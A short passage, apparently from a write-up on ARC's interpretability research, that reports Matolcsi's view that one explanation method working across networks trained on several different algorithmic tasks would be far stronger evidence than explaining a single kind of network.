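Matolcsi would be extremely impressed if ARC found one method that could explain several networks trained on different algorithmic tasks, and would then have some hope that the method could extend to real data. An explanation of only one kind of network, such as those that find the second-largest number, would be much weaker evidence.
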